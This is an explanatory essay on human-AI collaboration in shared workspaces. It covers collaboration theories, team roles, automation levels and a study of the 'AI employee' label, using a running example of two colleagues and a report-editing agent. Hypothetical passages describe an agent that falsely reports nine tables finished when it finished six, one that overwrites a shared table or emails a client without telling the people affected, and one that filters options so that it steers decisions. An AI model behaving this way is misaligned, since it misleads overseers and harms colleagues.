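# What counts as good collaboration when an AI agent acts alongside people

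## What does it mean for an AI agent to share an environment with people?

An AI agent is an AI system that perceives an environment and takes actions that change it. The environment can be physical, like a warehouse floor, or digital, like a folder of documents or an email account. People share an environment with the agent when they can change it too, so each one's actions affect the situation in which the others work. Researchers study this under several names, including human-AI teaming, human-agent collaboration and human-robot interaction. In all these fields, they need a way to tell whether the joint work is going well. They can evaluate a system that only answers questions by grading its answers, but for an agent that edits a document or moves an object, they also need to consider how its actions change what its partners must deal with.

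### From answering to acting

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting upon it. The 1995 and 2020 wordings, both quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), barely differ. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser's definition, which appears in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), adds that the agent is itself part of the environment and acts on it over time "so as to effect what it senses in the future". An agent's action now therefore changes its own later input. In a shared environment, it also changes everyone else's later input, whether or not they asked the agent to act.

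*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, with a language model determining which actions to take, in what order and how many while the task is running. The agent acts through tools such as database queries, code execution, email and messaging. In one example, a financial analyst agent queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. Only the email changes anything for another person, so a system can use tools heavily and still share very little with anybody. The steps that matter for joint work are those that write to something other people read.

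A chatbot mostly affects its environment through the person who reads its replies. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) defines a chatbot's agency as a capacity for goal-directed action that lets it respond to users, influence their decisions and adapt to context. If a chatbot's reply contains a wrong figure, the figure doesn't enter a report until somebody copies it in, and that person has a chance to catch the error. An agent with write access puts the figure into the report directly.

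An AI agent can act on a shared environment using only words, since sending an email affects its recipient. A product's label doesn't settle whether it can act in this way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, describes a chatbot that can call on a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person sees a chat window, but whether anything outside the window changes depends on what the agent behind it has permission to do.

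### A report in a shared folder

Suppose two colleagues, Ines and Paul, have until Friday to finish a report for a client. An agent can edit the files in their shared folder and send email from the team's account. On Thursday afternoon, Ines is rewriting the analysis and Paul is writing the summary. Paul has asked the agent to update the figures, and it replaces a table that both of them have been using.

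Every number in the new table is correct. Paul's summary is now wrong anyway, and Ines, who knew nothing of the request, spends a quarter of an hour looking for a mistake in her own calculations. Had Paul asked a chatbot, he would have received the same numbers in a chat window, and both texts would still agree with the old table. If the agent goes on to email the draft to the client, the damage is of another kind, because the folder's version history can bring back the old table and nothing can bring back the email. (When an agent should act, ask or only advise is a problem of its own.)

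One can state the situation exactly. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use a model known as a multiagent Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of players, a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, a reward R that depends on the state, and a transition function

T : S × A₁ × … × Aₙ × S → [0, 1],

which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all the players together. The notation makes no difference between people and AI systems. It does make plain that no player can work out the result of an action from that action alone. Paul's sentence about the March figures is right or wrong depending on what the agent does to the table in the same minute. If S describes the folder, a chatbot's reply leaves S as it was until somebody acts on it.

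For an office, the least realistic part of the model is the single reward R. The participants' objectives may coincide, partly overlap or conflict, as Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the research community on autonomous and multi-agent systems. For example, Ines may care about the analysis and Paul about the deadline.

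### The people around the agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a "user" as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services. In the folder that is Paul. Ines requested nothing, and the agent changed her working material all the same, so the word covers too few of the people concerned. Robotics has a finer vocabulary, which goes back to Scholtz's *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (2003). Mirsky and colleagues use four of its roles for agents in general:

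- A **supervisor** monitors and controls the system as a whole in the light of its goals. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) places this role at the level of the mission: the supervisor can change the plan. Paul is a supervisor when he settles what the report must contain and who may receive it.
- An **operator** works at the level of single actions, triggering them and checking that the machine carries them out correctly. Paul is an operator when he tells the agent to replace one table and then looks at the result.
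- A **peer** takes part in the task. In the account of Scholtz's roles in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019), a peer can suggest goals but leaves it to the supervisor to act on them. Ines, rewriting one section while the agent formats another, is a peer.
- A **bystander** shares neither the task nor its goal with the robot but occupies space that overlaps with the robot's, as *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) puts it. A colleague who keeps an unrelated spreadsheet in the same folder is one.

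Scholtz's fifth role, the mechanic, changes the hardware or the physical set-up. For a software agent, the nearest equivalent is the administrator who sets its permissions. *Live Document*, an online survey of human-robot interaction, adds the "information consumer", who uses what a robot reports but doesn't control the robot. The client who reads the finished report fits that description fairly well.

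Bystanders can influence what an agent does, although their name suggests otherwise. According to *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, they may have access to some of the available actions, most likely without knowing in advance which ones. A client who answers the agent's email is in that position if the agent treats replies as instructions. Bystanders can also influence an agent without sending a message, since a robot may change its path just because somebody is standing there.

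None of these roles is permanent. Paul moved from supervisor to operator within an hour and was writing his own section in between. A person's current role still matters because, as Mirsky and colleagues note, it helps determine what they are accountable for, what they can observe, and whether they are a party to the interaction. Ines was busy with her own section, so she was in no position to see the request that changed her table.

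### Where researchers study this

Shared digital workspaces are most like the folder. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, built one for planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. The person and the agent can both act on the workspace without waiting for a turn. Either can send the other several messages in a row, and can use a separate action to signal that they are waiting for the other to continue.

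Some parts of this workspace are shared and some are private. In travel planning, the search window is private, but both the person and the agent can edit the itinerary. In data analysis, both can see the data, the code notebook and the text. A person can glance at the screen to see what has changed, but a program needs a signal, so the framework sends notifications. Everyone is notified when a shared part changes or after a long period of inactivity. A change to a private part goes to its owner, and a message goes to its recipients. Other test beds allow less. In CowPilot, a system for browsing the web jointly, a person can pause, reject or replace the agent's steps, but the two take turns.

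Collaborative Gym has a simulated version and a live one. In the simulated version, a language model plays the person and has hidden information about the task and what that person wants, while the search tools draw on fixed databases. In the live version, real people work through a web page, and the tools are real ones such as Google Maps.

Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a popular video game, reduces the shared environment to two cooks in a kitchen. At each time step, a cook moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it, for instance by setting an onion on a counter. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait twenty time steps, dish out the soup and serve it, which earns every player a reward of 20. The original game doesn't let players communicate in words, so each has to infer the other's plan from the other's movements.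 If both head for the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024).

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a dish without the other. Asymmetric Advantages tests whether they divide the work according to which stations each can reach quickly, and Coordination Ring makes them pass each other on the way between opposite corners. In Counter Circuit, cooks do better if they think to hand onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports its results separately for these five kitchens. Other researchers have extended the game. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023), for example,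 adds deadlines to orders, deducts points for late dishes, and lets the player and the AI talk or type to each other.

Robots share physical spaces with people, such as a room, a field or a disaster site. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes how search and rescue operators step in where communication allows, either by guiding a robot or by driving it remotely, for instance when it is stuck. Simulated homes present some of the same problems without the hardware. A person and an agent move through the same virtual rooms and fetch or put away the same objects.

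In flight and rescue simulators, each party has a more specialised job. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) lists who does what in 54 experiments from 53 papers. In one simulated reconnaissance mission, an AI navigator works out the flight plan, a human pilot flies and a human photographer takes the pictures. In one rescue simulation, the agent clears rubble and enters buildings, the person assesses and treats the victims, and either can carry a victim to safety. In a cockpit study, the AI only suggests alternative airports in an emergency, and two people land the plane.

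Live workplaces matter most in practice, because there the agent has real accounts and its mistakes affect real colleagues. But they hardly appear in Hughes and Habli's sample, which consists of 29 experimental or simulated set-ups, 17 commercial games, 6 games or platforms that researchers made for the purpose, and 2 studies in educational settings such as coursework.

### Human-AI teams, and what the experiments study

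Human-AI teaming took much of its vocabulary from research on human teams, a good part of which was military. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of the field written with military operations in mind, traces field studies of military teams back to the 1950s and 1960s. It also draws on supervisory control, the study of how a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. It adopts Cuevas and colleagues' 2007 definition of a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one AI system "requiring collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion".

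On its own, that definition would cover almost any combination of a person and a computer. The committee narrows it by requiring that team members depend on one another and that the AI have some autonomy. A soldier's map and helmet are not team members, even though the soldier relies on them. Neither are people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the word "team" because it may mislead users about what a machine can do. He prefers that designers say "supertools" or "active appliances". The committee keeps the word but concedes that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates. It also denies that calling an AI system a teammate gives it equal authority or responsibility.

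Experimenters have drawn the boundary more loosely. Hughes and Habli coded each study by how its team members depend on one another. In *sequential* work (22 studies), one member must act before another can. *Reciprocal* work (14 studies) goes back and forth between two members, and in *intensive* work (18 studies) all members interact as a unit. Hughes and Habli also grouped studies that matched in roles, leadership and communication. The largest group, which they call the AI Assistant, has 18 studies, about a third of the sample. Typically the AI recommends a label for a picture, and a person who could do the whole task alone makes the final decision.

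Hughes and Habli also give a higher figure: 25 studies, or 46 per cent, would drop out if counting as a team required an AI that has unique capabilities and is more than a tool. These 25 are not all studies of assistants. Seven would drop out because the human and the AI have interchangeable roles, and in some of those seven the AI acts as fully as the person does. In matches of the video game *Rocket League*, for example, both drive vehicles and try to score.

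The number of studies in which the AI acts on the world may be more telling for the folder. The AI advises in 32 of the 54 studies. In 17 it performs what Hughes and Habli call psychomotor action, such as controlling an aircraft or moving a figure around a map. They left out actions confined to the computer through which people communicate with the AI, so their count would not include an agent that edits a file. The number of studies with agents that act in any sense is therefore probably higher than 17, though advice is still the more common subject.

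The sample has other gaps. Hughes and Habli searched titles and keywords for the phrase "human-AI team", up to April 2025, and excluded papers specifically about building AI systems. This method would tend to miss technical work on coordination, which includes many agents that act. One author coded the papers. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched much more widely and kept 133 studies. They required a relatively autonomous agent working with people towards a shared goal and excluded mere tool use, though their search also covered decision-support systems. The share of assistants therefore depends a good deal on how reviewers select the papers.

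Hughes and Habli warn that a finding from one type of team is unlikely to hold for a very different one, and this seems true for Ines and Paul. Only 7 of the papers they reviewed studied two people working with one AI. The most similar group contains 11 studies of teams in which three or more members with different roles work closely together. In 10 of these, the team would disband after a single task, whereas Ines and Paul will still be sharing a folder next month. A study of how people weigh a recommended label is relevant when the agent proposes a new table and waits for Paul to accept it, but much less so when the table has already changed, because in such a study nothing happens until the person decides.

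## What makes joint work a collaboration, and can an AI agent take part in one?

Ines, Paul and the agent all change the same report, but three strangers with access to the folder could do that too. Philosophers have spent about four decades trying to say what more is needed for a collaboration. Two people who avoid each other on a crowded pavement, for example, adjust their steps to one another, but they aren't taking a walk together. Most accounts explain the difference by the participants' intentions, beliefs and commitments. These accounts are awkward to apply to an AI agent because people disagree about whether it has any of these.

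### Intentions that fit together

The philosopher Michael Bratman calls the full form of acting together "shared cooperative activity". According to Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003), it has three features: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to mutual support. If Ines and Paul are writing a report together in this sense, each adjusts to what the other is doing, each wants the report written (perhaps for different reasons), and each will help if the other gets stuck.

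Bratman builds this out of ordinary individual intentions. Roughly, two people share an intention to do J when:

1. each intends that they do J;
2. each intends that they do J because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh;
3. all this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans mesh when the people involved can carry them all out together. Ines's plan for a long analysis meshes with Paul's plan for a short summary. If she means to use the March figures and he means to use the April ones, their subplans don't mesh, even though both want the same report. J also has to be something people could do without cooperating, such as producing a report, because otherwise the definition of cooperation would be circular.

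Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, thinks that individual intentions aren't enough. On her view, people who act together have a joint commitment, which none of them can cancel alone and which obliges each of them to the others. If Paul stopped writing on Thursday, Ines could complain that he had let her down. Bratman replies in *Two faces of our idea of acting together* that these obligations are separable from acting together, and that a shared intention can be built from the same elements as an individual's plans. If Gilbert is right, an AI agent probably can't act together with Ines, because it is hard to see how it could owe her anything. Bratman's account leaves the question open.

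### The duty to tell one's partners

Computer scientists wanted a definition precise enough to predict when partners need to communicate. Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) contrasts ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following signs and rules, with a convoy, where they travel together. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes's *On Acting Together* (1990) explains why good individual intentions aren't enough to make a convoy. In its example, driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A then realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The convoy can also break up without either driver changing his mind, for example if B pulls over with engine trouble and A concludes that B now knows the way.

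Their solution begins with a single party. Someone has a *persistent goal* p if they believe that p isn't true yet, want it to become true, and go on wanting this until they believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for wanting it has gone. For a member of a team, Levesque and colleagues define a *weak goal*:

WG(x, y, p) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)]
∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))]
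∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]

Here BEL stands for belief, MB for mutual belief, ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always". Party x has a weak goal if x is still pursuing p, or believes that p is true or impossible and wants y to know. Two parties have a joint commitment when they mutually believe that p isn't true yet and that both want it to be. They must also keep believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that it is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

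In a joint commitment, a party who privately discovers that the goal is out of reach may stop pursuing it, but is then committed to telling the partner. Suppose an agent has a joint commitment with Paul to update nine tables, and finds that the data for one of them are missing. It could simply stop if the goal were only its own, but because the commitment is joint, it has to tell Paul. It also has to tell him if it succeeds, which a designer may overlook because the new tables are already in the folder.

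Levesque and colleagues assume that the parties can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is a strong assumption for an office where people leave messages unread. Joint action may not need full mutual belief. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, describe cases of joint behaviour without it and propose that a variant, "action-stamped" common belief, is in a sense necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. Roughly, each party must have the right beliefs about the others when it performs its own action, but the parties needn't all have them at the same time. This condition is much more realistic for people and an agent who work in the same folder at different hours.

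### Plans that are still incomplete

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus explain collaboration in terms of plans. They revised an earlier model by Grosz and Candace Sidner, which extended Martha Pollack's account of how one person has a plan. For Pollack, someone who plans to do α believes that doing certain smaller actions, which form a "recipe", would amount to doing α. They also believe they can do each of these actions, intend to do each, and intend to do α by doing them. A shared plan distributes these beliefs and intentions over a group and adds mutual beliefs about the recipe and who can do what.

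Grosz and Kraus allow for collaborators who know only part of the recipe for a task, as most people do when they start a job. They also distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* it happen. Ines can't intend to write Paul's summary, since that is his task, but she can intend that it be finished. This gives her a reason to help him and to stay out of his way. An agent that replaced a table for Paul with no regard for Ines's analysis would lack anything corresponding to this second kind of intention.

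Their model also covers contracting an action out. A contractor, such as a printer working for a publisher, does part of the work without having to share the plan for the whole. Some AI agents may be better described as contractors than as collaborators. That is fine as long as the contracted step doesn't disturb anyone else's work, as replacing a table that two people are using would.

### The basic compact and the ten challenges

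*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) draws on conversations, relay races, highway driving and football coaching. It gives two criteria for joint activity: the parties intend to work together, and what each does depends in some significant way on what the others do. If two researchers write half a paper each and somebody pastes the halves together, the work is parallel rather than joint.

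Parties to a joint activity make what Klein and colleagues call a *basic compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to take part and do the work that coordination requires. They give up some short-term goals for the joint activity, correct misunderstandings they notice, and tell the others before dropping out. In Klein and colleagues' version of the convoy, Alice slows down and avoids a shorter but more complicated route because Bob is behind her. It isn't enough for a third person to tell Alice that Bob will be following, because Bob can't be sure she agreed. Ines is worse off than Bob because nobody told her that Paul had made an arrangement with the agent that affected her work.

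Klein and colleagues' account covers more than Cohen and Levesque's. Highway drivers aren't a team in either account, but for Klein and colleagues they do have a compact, since each gives way to others to get home safely. This broader account is useful for thinking about bystanders in a shared folder. A colleague with an unrelated spreadsheet shares no goal with the agent, but can reasonably expect it not to rename her file.

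The same group of researchers listed ten challenges for anyone who wants to make an automated system a "team player". The system would have to:

1. enter into a basic compact, and signal when it can't or won't continue;
2. model what the other participants intend and how the activity is going;
3. be reasonably predictable, and predict others;
4. be directable;
5. make its status and intentions obvious to its teammates;
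6. interpret their signals about their own status and intentions;
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. treat plans as provisional and work them out with others;
9. help direct attention to what matters most;
10. help keep down the cost of coordinating.

Some of these conflict. An agent that adapts to Ines's habits may become harder for her to predict. If it announces every cell it changes, its status is obvious, but she'll soon stop reading the announcements.

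### Three working requirements

Ten challenges are a lot to check, and Bratman's conditions refer to states of mind that nobody can inspect. One can get from both to something more practical by asking what partners need in order to do what the accounts describe. To respond to what a partner is doing, they have to be able to see it. To make their subplans mesh, they have to foresee what the partner will do next. And when the plans turn out not to mesh, somebody has to be able to change what is happening. This gives three requirements:

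- **Observability**: the others can tell what a party has done, what it is doing and whether it is in difficulty, in time to make use of this.
- **Predictability**: the others can foresee what it will do well enough to plan their own actions around it.
- **Directability**: the others can redirect what it is doing while it is under way.

All three apply in both directions, so an agent also has to observe and anticipate people and let their actions redirect it. Partners also need common ground, which is a large subject in practice and is covered separately.

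*Observability* failed on Thursday afternoon. The folder's version history recorded the new table, but Ines had no reason to open it. A record isn't enough if people don't know there is something to look for. The agent couldn't observe Ines either, if it had no indication that she was using the old figures. This kind of failure is more dangerous in aviation. When ice builds up on one wing, the automation can compensate for the uneven lift without any visible sign until it reaches its limit. The crew then has to take over late and unprepared.

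*Predictability* can fail on its own, even when the agent announces everything it does. Suppose Paul asked the agent last week to update the figures, and it changed the numbers in the tables. This week he makes the same request, and it also rounds the numbers to the nearest thousand and rewrites two sentences of his summary. Both people can see every change, and each change may be an improvement. But Paul had just spent an hour on those two sentences, and he wouldn't have if he had known the agent would rewrite them.

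*Directability* can fail even when people can see what an agent is doing and predict what it will do next. For example, the agent might be working through nine tables in order, with a progress bar showing where it is. At the third table, Ines notices that it is using a file with an error in it. She writes to it, but it reads messages only between jobs, or it accepts instructions only from Paul, who is at lunch. She can predict the errors in the remaining six tables but can't prevent them. If the last step is an email to the client, stopping the agent after it is sent doesn't help.

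### Can an agent meet the conditions?

Levesque and colleagues allow for machines in their theory. They use masculine pronouns throughout but ask the reader to include "its" for robots, and they describe the theory as groundwork for computational systems that reason about action. They define commitment by when a party keeps a goal, when it may drop it, and what it must do then, without reference to what commitment feels like. All of these conditions can be compared with what an agent does.

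Some agents will fail the comparison. Suppose the agent in the folder stops after the sixth table because it has reached its operator's step limit. The tables aren't finished, and finishing them isn't impossible, so a committed party would not be entitled to stop. The definition does allow an agreed expiry date, but only if both parties come to believe it has passed. If Paul knows about the limit and the agent tells him that it has been reached, the joint commitment ends properly. If the agent stops without telling him, or says it has finished nine tables when it has finished six, it has done what the drivers in the failed convoy did.

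The agent can at least partly meet Bratman's condition of mutual responsiveness. Shao and colleagues' workspace already notifies an agent when a person changes a shared part of it, and the agent can adjust its next step. Mutual support takes more. For example, before replacing a table, the agent could look for passages that depend on it and warn whoever is writing them. A critic can say that such support belongs to the designer who built it in, and that the agent itself doesn't care whether Paul's summary makes sense. Defenders of a functional view will answer that Paul needs only the warning. I think this answer works for the warning, which a designer can specify in advance, but less well for help that nobody foresaw. In those cases, a human colleague's concern for the result partly makes up for the lack of a specification.

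In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) note that accounts of joint action usually attribute particular states, such as shared intentions, to those who act jointly. They work towards an account that is based on collective goals and isn't committed to any such mechanism. If it succeeds, we could ask whether Paul's and the agent's actions are together directed at a finished report before settling what, if anything, the agent intends.

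The basic compact is more demanding. "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" argued in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people have. It suggested that agents might one day be team members in the way that a young child or a novice is, with a literal grasp of language and little sense of nuance. Part of that description no longer fits language-model agents, which can acknowledge a request, ask what it means and explain a problem in ordinary sentences. But fluency is weak evidence of a compact, because an agent can write "I'll let you know if anything changes" and then change a table without telling anyone.

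On the functional accounts, an AI agent can take part in a collaboration, but whether it does depends on how it acts in the particular case and towards whom. The agent in the folder partly met the conditions with Paul but met none of them with Ines. Gilbert's objection remains, and better engineering won't remove it. If acting together requires each party to owe something to the others, Paul or his employer has to take on those obligations in the agent's place.

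### "Teammate" or "tool"

People who call such systems teammates usually appeal to function and interdependence, as the National Academies committee did. "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" adds a design argument. It opposes the advice to build automation that people barely notice, because people need to think of the machine as a participant to keep track of what it does. The word "tool" can mislead here, since nobody expects a tool to alter a table while they are busy with something else.

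In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. He expects this to help leaders divide work between people and machines, and to make colleagues more willing to adopt the agents.

Shneiderman worries that the word misleads users. In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made a related case against robot teammates, arguing that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from their teams. Both objections concern what people expect, and a defender can reply that the word doesn't have to create those expectations. For example, people call a guide dog a partner without expecting it to have human abilities.

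Whether an AI agent can be accountable is a harder question. A company can train, reward, discipline or reassign a human employee, and the employee has something to lose. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "accountability wedge" that arises when people hold an AI system responsible even though only people can bear the consequences. One manager interviewed for the paper said that nobody would give the AI a bad performance review, and then said of a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* quotes another manager, whose workplace has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

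Defenders of "teammate" agree with its critics, at least in writing, about who should answer for mistakes. Fuller wants people to remain responsible for oversight and risk, and the National Academies committee takes a similar position. But most people who encounter an "AI teammate" at work will never read that qualification, so it matters how the word affects them without it.

Another objection is to the industry's aims. In MIT Technology Review's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, the economist Daron Acemoglu says that companies market agents as replacements for people, which he calls "a losing proposition", when they should be improving what people can do. One could accept this and still call an agent a teammate, provided it doesn't replace the people on the team.

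### What the "AI employee" label did in an experiment

The same article, O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), reported that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. In the March 2026 draft of the study, Wiles and colleagues found this drop among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, but no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, give the same figure as a finding from more than 1,200 managers, and Fortune (2026) also described the drop as if it applied to everyone who saw the label.

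The researchers, from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group's research institute, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said that their organisation puts AI agents on such charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment, and 813 remained after an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Everyone in a field received the same documents, either job descriptions or budgets. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, another that ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

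Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews by F1, which combines recall (the share of errors a manager caught) and precision (the share of the manager's flags that were right) into a number between 0 and 1. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table shows the effect of the "AI employee" story compared with the "AI tool" story.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
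|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of review (F1) | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility they gave to themselves | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility they gave to the AI system | +3.2 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points |

For managers with AI agents on the chart, F1 fell by 0.069 from an average of 0.44, or about 16 per cent, which is the figure in the draft. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports the same figure from a version dated 1 July. The share of errors caught fell further, by 7.1 points from 37 per cent, or about 19 per cent. The draft doesn't explain where the 18 per cent reported in the press comes from.

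The subgroup is small. If it included 23 per cent of the 813 managers, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each story, and some of them submitted no review. The difference between the two kinds of organisation is significant at the 5 per cent level for F1 but only at the 10 per cent level for responsibility. Managers were also not randomly assigned to organisations. Organisations with agents on the chart were larger on average, and more of their participants held lower managerial posts. Wiles and colleagues checked daily AI use, firm size and the technology industry, and none of these reproduced the pattern. This makes those three explanations less likely but doesn't rule out other differences. The public part of the trial's registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), mentions no comparison by organisational chart, and the full analysis plan isn't public,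 so outsiders can't tell whether the team had planned the comparison in advance.

The stories differed in more than the label. The finance managers in the "tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool and had used it themselves to draft the budgets. Those in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, reported to them and had drafted the budgets. People may check work more carefully when they have produced it themselves with new software, whatever the software is called. Wiles gives a similar explanation in Dunham's article, that if you start calling your spreadsheet Steve, you may come to think that Steve made the mistake. The experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effects of who drafted the budgets and how long the AI had been in use.

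The additional requests for review may have been sensible, although Wiles interprets them as managers "kicking it down the road". The rules rewarded managers for asking for another reviewer if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking otherwise. The average manager in the "tool" group caught about 41 per cent, so asking was often the right decision. In organisations with AI agents on the organisation chart, the "AI employee" story made these decisions match the managers' performance more closely. Managers given that story reviewed less well, but they also seem to have been more willing to get help.

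None of this tests how an agent behaves. ALEX-3 was a paragraph of text attached to finished documents. Nobody could watch it work, ask it a question or stop it, and it never told anyone it was in difficulty. A label may weaken people's checking even when the agent is observable, predictable and directable, or the agent's good conduct may prevent this. An experiment would have to vary both the label and the agent's conduct to find out.

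Wiles advises that each agent should have a particular owner who answers for what it does. In the folder case, the owner would presumably be Paul. The rule would settle whom the client should complain to about a wrong figure, and it might lead Paul to check the new table more carefully. Ines would still have spent her quarter of an hour looking for the mistake, unless owning the agent also required Paul to tell her what the agent was about to change.

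## When should the agent act, ask or only advise?

When Paul made his request on Thursday afternoon, his agent could have given him the new figures in a chat window or asked whether it should replace the table. Instead it replaced the table at once, which was the quickest of the three options for Paul but the worst for Ines. An agent with write access faces this choice at nearly every step, and the right answer depends on what the step does and whom it affects.

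### What separates advice from action

When an agent only advises, a person makes the final decision and can catch an error before it takes effect. If the agent acts instead, people find the error afterwards, so it matters whether they can undo the action. They can undo a change to a table, for example, but not a sent email.

Advice can also determine a decision if the person sees only the options the agent shows. Suppose the agent finds eleven possible data sources for the report and shows Paul the two it rates highest. Paul chooses between them, but the agent has already rejected the other nine. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) argues that any system that gathers options may hold more power than the person who picks one, if the system can filter the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are.

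Sometimes there is no time for advice. The National Academies committee notes that in cyber defence, an AI system may have to act on its own because a person would be too slow. US fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. People credit it with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

An agent's actions also affect people who didn't ask for them, as Ines found out, so reversibility alone is a poor test of whether the agent should act. Paul could undo the change in a few seconds, but Ines would still have lost the time.

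The last difference is who answers for the result. If Paul copies a figure into the report, he answers for it, but if the agent enters the figure, the agent's owner does. The owner therefore needs a real chance to stop the action, or they would be taking the blame for something they couldn't prevent.

### Four stages and ten levels

Automation researchers had a more detailed way of describing these choices long before language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages of a task that a machine can take over, each to a different extent:

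- **Gathering information:** the agent finds the latest sales data.
- **Analysis:** it works out the totals and notices that the March figure has changed.
- **Decision:** it concludes that the table in the report needs replacing.
- **Execution:** it replaces the table.

Paul might leave the first two stages entirely to the agent and keep the other two for himself.

The best-known scale for the extent of automation has ten levels and comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated underwater robots. Most later work uses a shortened version of their table, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce. The right-hand column applies the scale to the shared folder.

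| Level | What the computer does | In the folder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Paul finds and enters the figures himself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The agent lists every data source |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the two most recent sources |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It shows Paul one new table |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It replaces the table once Paul says yes |
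| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It replaces the table in ten minutes unless Paul objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It replaces the table and tells Paul |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Paul has to ask what changed |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Paul may or may not hear of the change |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Paul has no say |

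Level 5 is an *approval gate*, a point at which an action takes effect only after a named person approves it. Level 6 looks only slightly different, but if Paul is at lunch, the table changes without him once the veto period ends, whereas at level 5 nothing happens until he comes back. A veto period may be good enough for a table that he can restore, but it offers no protection for an email to the client unless somebody is watching.

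The scale covers only one computer and one person. Paul could set the agent to level 7, and it would tell him about every change, but Ines would still not know about any of them.

Parasuraman and his co-authors judge how much to automate mainly by how automation affects people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. They also consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions are.

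The experiments that the National Academies committee reviewed found that more automation improves results while everything works, but makes people more dependent on it, so failures can do more damage. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect". Reliability can make the problem worse, because people have less reason to monitor a system that rarely fails. Automation also frees people to do other work, which takes their attention away from the system.

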